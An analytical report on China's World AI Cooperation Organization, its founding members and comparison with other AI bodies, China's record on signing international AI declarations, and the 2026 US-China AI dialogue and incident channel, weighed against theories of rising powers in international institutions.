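WAICO's 29 founding signatories were China, 12 other Asian countries, 10 African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela (Reuters, cited in Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Another eight countries signed on July 30 and 31, according to China Central Television.

| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30 and 31 |
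|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Qatar, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and four others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and seven others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

A ninth signature brought the total to 38 by mid-August, and it was still 38 when Guo spoke in November. Some governments may have held back because of the State Department's draft letter telling countries to choose between the two camps, but the willing countries may also have just signed early.

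Qatar's status as a founding member of WAICO is uncertain. kt.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names it as a founder, citing Kazakhstan's AI ministry. But Reuters knew of no country besides Kazakhstan in both WAICO and Pax Silica, and Qatar is in Pax Silica. If the ministry is right, Qatar, which signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, is also a founding member of China's organization.

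No G7 country was among the founders or the eight countries that joined later. India, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also appear to be absent, since all four belong to Pax Silica and Reuters found only Kazakhstan in both groups. India's absence is the most awkward for Beijing, because India is a fellow BRICS member and the largest developing country besides China. The AIIB attracted many more rich countries.

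The United States and its main allies are not members of WAICO, so the organization lacks most of the leading AI developers outside China. It could not run an effective safety regime for frontier AI even if its members gave it the power. It can provide training, promote Chinese open models and help a large group of governments agree on a common position.

### Measuring WAICO against other bodies

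The most systematic comparison of WAICO with other institutions dates from June 2026, a month before the signing. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI bodies, laws and declarations on what they emphasize, how open their membership is, and how much institutional structure they have. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

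To measure emphasis, they scored each text 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several themes, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. A positive total means a text leans toward sovereignty and development. The membership score runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. For machinery, a body gets one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

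| Body or text | Emphasis | Openness of membership | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

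Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no established multilateral body both focuses on development and opens membership to all without a test of values. They also find that none of the eight Western or like-minded bodies made development a central goal, while six of the other seven did.

The US-led network of safety institutes, which resembles the body OpenAI proposes, had the narrowest membership of all fifteen. If OpenAI's plan grew out of that network, China would be asking to join a small group that began by choosing members with similar values.

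The gap that WAICO supposedly fills is less clear than the study suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and strongly emphasizes development, and it scored only half a point below China's 2023 Initiative. Half a point is the smallest step in the scoring, so one different judgment could have made the scores equal. The formula also slightly favors the sovereignty and development side, because it adds three themes and subtracts two. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, even though it favored neither side.

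Guey and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They didn't test whether independent scorers would agree, and fifteen cases are a small part of the field. They also scored WAICO on what its founders said they wanted, but scored some of the others on negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

They predicted that most members would be developing countries, that the agreement would have no political test for membership, and that few countries would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. The first prediction has clearly come true. The second probably has too, since the signatories include both Brazil and Iran. On the third, Brazil and Serbia belong to both organizations, but the overlap looks small.

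The study's machinery score for WAICO, which measures whether certain institutional features exist but not whether they work, is out of date. WAICO now has a charter, voting rules, a list of signatories and apparently a secretariat. Under the study's method, these would raise its score from 1 to 4, level with the Global Partnership on AI, and a published budget would raise it to 5.

### Forum, instrument or bargaining chip

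Beijing presents WAICO as a forum for countries that others have left out. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in November that developing countries are seriously underrepresented in AI governance. Xi said at a conference in Shanghai that founding the organization answered "the call of the Global South", and Guterres said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

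The complaint is fair, since most developing countries have had little say in the Western bodies. WAICO offers them an equal vote and some practical help. According to state media, China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, though The Next Web noted that nobody had independently confirmed this.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) describes WAICO as a tool for spreading China's state-centered view of technology. He expects Beijing to build agreement on AI inside WAICO first and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. As a precedent for this approach, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution in 2024 linking AI to development and national sovereignty, and China co-chairs a group of supporters with Zambia. Basu also expects WAICO to expand China's network of AI cooperation centers, which already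 includes one with Laos.

These two accounts are more compatible than they look. Guey and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the project, reach a similar conclusion about how it would work and call it "a caucus with an address". A poor country can get real help from a forum that also increases Chinese influence, much as countries did from American-led institutions after 1945. The main question is whether members could use WAICO to oppose China when their interests differ. The voting rule allows it, but no member has tried yet.

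Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Thirty-seven governments besides China have since signed, which weakens his point, but signing commits them to little until they ratify. He is probably right that most of them don't want to choose between Chinese and Western views of AI. Many can support stronger state control over technology and still want American chips.

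WAICO could also give China more leverage over the terms of any future US-led body, because having its own organization makes exclusion less harmful to China. But there is little sign that Beijing founded WAICO as a bargaining chip. The US government has offered China no seat to bargain over, and China would not have needed to be the first to ratify if it wanted to keep its options open.

WAICO would also be hard for China to bargain away. China could stop funding it, but dissolving or sidelining it would offend the other members, whose support was much of the reason for founding it. Giving it up would also not give Washington the safety assurances it would want most, because WAICO has no control over frontier models. Washington would benefit more if WAICO's members agreed to shared technical standards. China might be able to help secure that agreement, but it could not promise it under WAICO's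 voting rule.

### Whether China treats the other members as equals

On paper, WAICO's members have equal votes, and there is no sign that the agreement gives any of them duties that the others do not share. By those measures, WAICO is closer to the principles in the 2023 Initiative than the AIIB is. Guo counted all 38 signatories as founding members, including those that signed two weeks late, a status China did not get at the WTO.

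Other members had less say over the rules than China, which proposed WAICO, chose Shanghai as its home, and was stepping up preparations in June 2026 while inviting others to join. Governments may have negotiated parts of the text privately, but those that signed after the first 29 joined on terms that were already set. They probably didn't mind much, because the terms were equal and the duties light.

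The members are most unequal in technology. China is the only one with AI companies near the frontier, so most of the others will buy from it or learn from it. Basu warns that Chinese language models may automatically censor topics such as the right to protest wherever people use them. A member could raise this in the Council, but the Council has no known power to make a Chinese company change its models.

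Members can get many Chinese models without asking Beijing's permission. Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than three billion times in six months, according to figures in The Next Web, compared with 227 million for Meta's Llama models in 2026. Because anyone can download these models, a country that left WAICO could keep using the ones it had. That makes access less of a political tool than it would be in Altman's forum, where it would depend on following the rules. But Chinese companies could stop releasing their best new models openly.

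### Whether WAICO would keep China out of a US-led body

WAICO's public description does not bar members from joining an American organization, so any ban on belonging to both would come from Washington. Xinhua wrote that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties. Kazakhstan joined a US-led initiative before WAICO existed. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on June 25, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later.

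Kazakhstan's example is weak evidence about China, however. A country between two large powers gains by joining the organizations each of them leads, and nobody expects it to lead either one. China founded an organization based on sovereign equality, and it would have to explain to 37 other governments why it had accepted a lower rank in an American one. A joint arrangement in which China had the same duties as the United States would avoid much of that embarrassment.

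WAICO also makes the prestige of joining a US-led body worth less to China than it was before July 2026, because it already gives Beijing a leading role and a large audience. It does not provide advanced chips, information about American models or any assurance about how American companies train them, so a US-led body that offered those things would still give China a reason to join. One that mainly offered training and technical standards would compete with work WAICO already plans to do.

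The two organizations could also cooperate without either joining the other. WAICO can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, so a US-led body could become an observer and offer WAICO the same status. China would then deal with the US-led body as head of its own group instead of joining as a junior member. Beijing would find this easier to accept, but it would do little for frontier safety unless the two sides also agreed to test their models.

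## What China has signed, declined and negotiated on AI

China chose WAICO's rules itself, so its responses to other governments' drafts are a better guide to how it would respond to a US-led body. China has endorsed five of the ten prominent international statements on AI that other governments have sponsored since early 2023. It has also negotiated directly with the United States, and the two countries agreed to regular talks and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

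| Date | Event and host | Request | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague (Netherlands, South Korea) | Endorse general principles | Endorsed |
| From February 2023 | Declaration on military AI (United States) | Adopt American guidelines | Never endorsed |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park (Britain) | Recognize the risks of frontier AI | Signed |
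| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI (United States) | Support it at the General Assembly | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit (South Korea, Britain) | Work toward shared risk thresholds | Attended, did not sign |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity (China) | Help developing countries use AI | Sponsored |
| September 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul (South Korea) | Endorse a more detailed blueprint | Attended, did not endorse |
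| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Agreed |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris (France, India) | Support open and inclusive AI | Signed |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña (Spain) | Endorse practical steps | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi (India) | Widen access to AI | Endorsed |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Start a dialogue and an incident channel | Agreed |
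| November 2026 | Paris Call (France) | Outside testing and shared alerts | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump |

### The safety summits

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over objections from some of its own politicians. China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China's delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, repeated the call for equal rights made in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier.

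On the second day, Britain held a smaller session without China, where ten governments, the EU and leading AI companies agreed that states should help test new models before release. China signed the summit's general text but had no part in this agreement, which was the summit's most practical.

The next summit, in May 2024, was similarly divided. South Korea and Britain first held an online session for the leaders of ten countries and the EU. China took part only in the ministers' meeting the following day, where 27 countries and the EU signed a statement and China did not. The signatories promised, among other things, to work toward thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. China gave little public explanation for not signing. It may have disliked the thresholds or joining a day late, as it had disliked being a guest of the G8.

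The Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government. It was one of 16 developers that promised in Seoul to set limits on severe risks and to stop developing or releasing any model they could not keep within those limits. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying the company was helping to modernize China's military. The two events were formally unrelated, but other Chinese companies could see that signing a safety pledge would not protect them from American export controls.

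China signed again at the Paris summit in February 2025, along with about 60 other countries and organizations, but this time the United States and Britain refused. The declaration called for open, inclusive and safe AI and for smaller gaps between rich and poor countries, which is close to what Chinese diplomats normally ask for. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. A year later, China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mostly concerned access to AI and whose commitments were voluntary.

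France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, 2026, was more specific. The Next Web reported that six governments and ten companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Neither China nor the United States signed. It is unclear whether France asked China to sign, so this is the least certain of the five refusals.

### Military AI and the United Nations

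The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States were among about 60 governments that endorsed the first summit's short "call to action" for armed forces to use AI responsibly.

At the same summit, the United States announced its own declaration on military AI, with guidelines on testing, user training and oversight by senior officials. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration is not legally binding, but Washington wrote it, with some later input from partners, and invited other governments to adopt it.

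South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, where 61 countries endorsed a longer "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document. A foreign ministry spokesperson pointed to Xi's 2023 Initiative but gave no specific objection. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and both China and the United States declined.

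China's responses on AI and nuclear weapons can be compared more closely, because other governments put much the same idea to it three times in 2024. In May, Paul Dean, an American official, publicly asked China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. China did not make that promise. The Seoul blueprint in September also stressed human control over nuclear weapons, according to Reuters, and China did not endorse it. On November 16, in Lima, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision, and both governments published a sentence saying so.

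China thus accepted in a bilateral statement what it had declined to accept in texts by the United States and its allies. The comparison is imperfect, because the blueprint covered many other subjects that China might have disliked, and negotiators may simply have needed six months. It is still the best evidence in the AI record that China cares about who writes a text as well as what it contains.

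The United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for civilian use, and negotiated the wording with other members for more than three months. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors when the Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024. The United States then co-sponsored China's resolution on helping developing countries, which passed in July, also without a vote. The Chinese text called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, a principle Chinese diplomats cite when arguing against export controls. Each government could accept the other's resolution partly because neither resolution required it to do anything.

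### The safety institutes and China's counterpart

The leaders who met online in May 2024 without China also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government offices that study and test advanced models. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

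China had no such institute at the time, which gave the founders a simple reason to leave it out. Three months later, Chinese experts launched China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside the Paris summit. By then the network's members had agreed on its purpose and begun joint work.

The fullest account of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. The paper found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI, including those with other countries' institutes. The association also advises the Chinese government.

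CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organizations, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other participants include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its prominent members include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Its leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues believed them but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

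Unlike the American and British institutes, the association does not test frontier models itself. Some of its members do, and they have checked, for instance, whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes unclear. One participant, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry.

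This structure would not by itself keep China out of the network, since Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organizations and were founding members. CnAISDA's lack of authority over companies is a bigger problem. It can compare testing methods with foreign experts, but it cannot promise that a Chinese company will hand over a model. If a US-led body relied on national institutes to do the testing, China would have to give some office authority over companies before it could participate fully.

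Singer and colleagues thought the government backed the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and less out of fear of catastrophic risks. They also saw the association as a sign that Beijing was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN. If Beijing had wanted only to obstruct the safety institutes, it would have had little reason to copy them. China does not appear to have joined the network since, and there is no public sign that the members have invited it.

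### Talks between the two governments

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026 by agreeing to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Researchers at Fudan University (2026) welcomed the two governments' more pragmatic approach to AI. DigiChina's forum of American and Chinese specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more doubtful about what the new talks would achieve.

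Former American officials told Chow that such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses in AI. Beijing could learn the same things about the United States, so both governments have reason to attend but disclose little.

On September 20, when Bessent met He Lifeng in Manhattan, the United States proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Xi arrived at the White House four days later. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described the idea as a channel for communication, nothing like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue.

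China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI that week, apparently not counting the Geneva talks (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That morning, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI must always be under human control.

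### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments announced their agreement on September 26. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists two commitments: to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two.

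The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's announcement used "AI" throughout, and so did Chinese officials afterward. The name itself matters little, but the two governments were describing their agreement differently within a day of announcing it.

Both sides have the same light duties, which are to attend talks and keep a communication channel open. Neither has promised to accept inspections, share a model or delay a release. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China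 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Honestly reporting an AI failure could put a government at a disadvantage, because a rival would learn of the failure and perhaps how it happened. China has been slow to use hotlines before. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Unless the two governments agree on which events they must report, either can stay silent without clearly breaking its word.

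The White House does not want the dialogue to grow into an institution. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent was more ambitious, saying on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Reuters, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*). China has not publicly confirmed that part of the agenda.

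It is unclear whether the November round took place. On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, without naming it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes still listed the round as due on November 17. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange did happen, but the leaders were unlikely to have compared testing methods.

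### "Minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterward that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The guardrails are at most a shared sentiment, since neither government has published a text, a list of banned uses or a date for agreeing on either.

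The next day Bessent described a more definite result, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said but much vaguer, and the account does not mention guardrails or military operations. In Lima, both governments published the same commitment, so outsiders could be sure what each had accepted. The Lima statement remains the firmer of the two until Beijing confirms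 Bessent's version.

### Beijing's replies to US-led groups

Chinese officials have responded similarly each time to American coalition-building on AI. On August 19 a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about the State Department's draft letter telling countries not to belong to competing initiatives. Lin said that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" and that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Lin also asked for respect for countries' "digital sovereignty". A right to choose partners would allow Kazakhstan, and China itself, to belong to both camps.

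After the September agreement, a reporter suggested that two-way talks were closer to the American model of AI governance than to China's, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk with the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In other words, China sees the talks as an addition to its existing policy.

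Guo also said the talks were part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a phrase the White House also uses. Xinhua's Chinese text uses *duideng* for "reciprocity", a word that can also mean equal footing. Beijing can therefore present the dialogue at home as a meeting of equals, but it would struggle to present a seat in a body chaired by Washington that way.

On November 16, after the United States and nine partners signed their declaration in San Francisco, Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should divide countries by ideology. When a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the coming summit, Mao said only that the two governments were in contact, Jiemian reported. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips the same day, but Xi still discussed AI with Trump three days later.

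Beijing dropped nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan, but it has so far kept the AI talks separate from its complaints about chips and coalitions. This is perhaps because it finds the AI talks useful or because they have required so little of it.

Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the three replies rule out China joining a US-led body. The spokespeople didn't say what terms China would accept, and they had no reason to offer any when answering reporters.

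### When China signs

China endorsed five of the ten statements that other governments sponsored. None of the ten is legally binding, so legal force can't explain why China did not endorse the other five. China may still require that such statements be non-binding before it endorses them, since the only binding AI agreement it is known to have signed is WAICO's treaty, which it proposed itself.

The host country explains little about China's choices either. China signed in The Hague, at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and refused twice in Seoul and once in Spain, all in countries allied to the United States. It also co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN, and the September 2026 agreement came out of a summit in Washington. The American declaration on military AI is the only one of the ten that the United States both wrote and managed outside the UN. China's refusal to endorse it is consistent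 with Beijing avoiding Washington's own projects, but one case is too few to show that it does.

China's role in drafting better explains which texts it accepted. It had a real chance to change the UN resolutions and co-wrote the bilateral statements, and it accepted all of them. It did not help draft the American military declaration, which it did not endorse. The summits are harder to judge because outsiders seldom know who changed which sentence. China signed at Bletchley and not in Seoul, but it would be circular to infer from this whether it had a say in each text.

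Across all ten cases, China endorsed the more general texts and did not endorse the more specific ones. It endorsed general principles in The Hague and at Bletchley Park, but declined when the next summit in each series moved on to a blueprint or to risk thresholds. It also endorsed the broad statements from Paris and New Delhi. The five texts it did not endorse all went further into testing, thresholds, alerts or military practice. But specificity is partly a matter of judgment, and someone who already knows which texts China refused could easily judge them to be more specific. The United States also stayed out of two of the five, so China is not alone in its reluctance to accept detailed commitments.

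The texts China has endorsed contain almost no duties, so its five endorsements are weak evidence that it would accept duties in a US-led body. No international agreement yet obliges China to do anything measurable about its frontier models. The incident channel could become the first to do so if the two governments define which incidents each must report and how quickly.

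## What separates acceptance from refusal

China has accepted very low rank in some bodies and rejected nearly equal terms in others, so rank alone can't explain its choices. The table scores fourteen cases on the five parts of junior status. A 0 means China's terms matched those of the leading members, a 1 means they were somewhat worse, and a 2 means they were much worse. The scores are rough judgments. The row on arms limits assumes a treaty like New START, because the three governments never drafted a treaty.

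| Case | Votes | Rules | Duties | Inspection | Access | Did the worse terms expire? | Gain on offer | Outside option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, since 1980 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, but its vote grew | Moderate | Poor, now better | Stayed |
| NPT, 1992 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Moderate | Fair | Joined after 24 years |
| Test ban, 1996 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None to expire | Small | Fair | Signed, never ratified |
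| WTO, 2001 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Some did | Large | Poor | Joined |
| Galileo, 2003 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No, they got worse | Small | Good | Joined, then drifted away |
| G8 guest, 2005 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Small | Poor until 2008 | Attended until 2009 |
| ITER, 2006 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Large | Fair | Joined |
| Arctic Council observer, 2013 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Small | Fair | Accepted |
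| IEA associate, 2015 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Small | Good | Accepted |
| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Almost none | Good | Did not endorse |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Small | Good | Signed |
| Three-way arms limits, since 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No text | Small | Good | Refused |
| Missile group, 2004 | – | – | – | – | – | No offer | Moderate | Fair | Members refused China |
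| Space station, to 2007 | – | – | – | – | – | No offer | Moderate | Fair | United States kept China out |

Adding up each row gives only a crude measure of how junior China's position was, because it counts a lost vote the same as an extra duty. Surprisingly, though, China accepted the three most junior positions, in Galileo and the Arctic Council (7 points each) and the WTO (6 points). The two proposals it turned down score only 1 and 3.

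China's potential gains and its alternatives explain more. China accepted heavy obligations specific to itself only at the WTO, where the gain was large and the alternatives were poor. It rejected two proposals that offered little and that it could easily do without. But the IEA and the Bletchley declaration also offered little, and China accepted both, probably because they required almost nothing of it. Arms limits would have required China to give up a lot even under equal rules, and the five parts don't measure that kind of sacrifice.

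No case scores a 2 for inspection. A US-led AI body would score a 2 if it used an American government office to examine Chinese models, so the cases provide very little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a demand for that kind of inspection.

### How far to trust the cases

The twelve offers and two exclusions are a small, non-random sample. These cases are well documented and resemble proposals for AI, which may make them unusual in other ways. With only two refusals, misclassifying one case could change the pattern. Anyone who scores the terms already knows how each case ended, and may rate the terms China refused as harsher for that reason.

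The cases also run from Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping, and over that time China's alternatives improved while its leadership became more nationalistic and Washington grew more hostile. If China's stronger position explains why it accepted in 2001 but refused in 2019, a better offer might still work, but it might not if the main cause was Xi. Foot and Zhang (2026), in *Bounded Ambition*, conclude that China's ability to bring about significant change varies considerably between institutions, so lessons from a bank may not apply to an inspectorate.

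It is also easy to mistake exclusion for refusal. China is missing from the space station and the missile group, for example, but it asked to join both. This problem is common. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025) reports on an analysis of more than 200 multilateral economic organizations, in which countries were significantly more likely to be members if they were geopolitically aligned with the other members. Rivals faced more conditions and longer delays. China may have received bad terms because it was a rival, and rivalry may also have made it reluctant to accept them. If so, the terms explain less of that reluctance than they seem to.

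China may also avoid asking to join when it expects rejection. It has never publicly sought full membership of the IEA, for example, and outsiders can't tell whether it doesn't want membership or doesn't expect to get it.

### What the theories predict

*China's Strategic Multilateralism*, by the political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector, explains China's behavior in international institutions by how good its outside options are and whether others consider it indispensable. If its outside options are poor, China will invest in supporting the institution. If they are good and others can do without it, it will free ride on established powers. If they are good and others consider it indispensable, it will threaten to withhold support until it wins concessions, which the book calls holding up. In global finance, the book traces a shift from accepting the existing arrangements to holding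 up, and in climate talks, a shift from holding up to investing.

For AI, this theory's prediction depends on what the body is for. An alliance that shares chips among friends doesn't need China, but a body meant to make frontier AI safe does. China has fairly good alternatives to joining a safety body, so Beijing would probably hold out for better terms. The climate talks suggest that a country can later stop holding out, so an early Chinese refusal might be an opening bid.

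In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy argues that institutions give way to dissatisfied members when those members have alternatives. Many organizations can distribute development aid, so a member unhappy with its share of the vote can credibly threaten to go elsewhere, and the organization has to adjust. Financial crises favor a single global lender that can monitor every country's banks and provide a lot of money at short notice. Its members have nowhere else to go, so it can resist change for decades. Japan sought more votes in the World Bank and the IMF in the 1980s, threatened to withhold money from both, and won them much faster at the World Bank. China's long wait for votes at the IMF and its founding of a development bank fit the same pattern.

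A threat to leave can also fail. In 1984 the United States threatened to quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, unless the main contributors got more say. It left when the other members refused, but serious reform came only in 1999.

AI training and technical standards resemble development aid, and WAICO already plans to offer both. Frontier safety is more like crisis lending, because both work badly when rival organizations each cover half the world. By Lipscy's reasoning, China would have little leverage over a global safety regime, since it has no good substitute for one. Kastner and colleagues would expect China to have a lot, because the regime can't succeed without it. Their prediction seems more plausible for AI, because a safety body couldn't replace the cooperation of one of the two countries that build most frontier models the way the IMF could replace one member's money.

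Both theories treat China's goals as fixed. Johnston's *Social States* argues that taking part in institutions can change how a country's officials behave, even when the change doesn't serve the country's material power. Officials may copy what others do, respond to praise and criticism, or come to agree with their foreign colleagues. Johnston studied Chinese diplomats in four security forums between 1980 and 2000 and found that growing contact led them to accept stricter arms control commitments. If the same happens in AI, even a minor seat with no vote might lead to larger commitments later.

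The test ban is Johnston's strongest example, but China has since turned against export control groups and declined nuclear talks, even though its officials have had far more contact with foreign officials since 2000. China may also be influencing the countries that try to socialize it. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) cites later work by Johnston, which found that China and the United States each follow some parts of the liberal order and contest others, so it is hard to tell which country is socializing the other.

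In *Prestige Matters*, a 2010 policy brief, Larson and Shevchenko argued that China contributes more when cooperation raises its prestige and lets it keep its own political identity. They recommended high-level dialogues and shared leadership, and warned against a "Concert of Democracies" because China and Russia would respond to exclusion by withdrawing cooperation or acting as spoilers. By this theory, China would reject Amodei's entente and welcome something like the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. It would also be more willing to carry out a policy it had chosen than the same policy under foreign pressure.

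The WTO is a problem for this view because China accepted terms there that its own citizens compared to national humiliation. Rohan Mukherjee, who studies rising powers, offers a possible answer in LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023). He says that rising powers want the great powers to recognize them as equals, so they cooperate with institutions that are open, meaning that newcomers can become leaders, and procedurally fair, meaning that the rules treat newcomers the same as the great powers. He considers the WTO and the NPT relatively open and fair, and the IMF only partly so.

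That ranking matches China's behavior, but a critic could have scored the WTO as unfair because it singled China out for special duties. Mukherjee judges fairness from China's perspective. Unless the evidence for that perspective is independent of what China did, his theory can explain almost any outcome. His historical cases are therefore more useful. Japan accepted a disadvantageous order in the early 1920s, including a smaller battle fleet than Britain's or America's, but abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, so a rising power's acceptance of a lower rank can be temporary.

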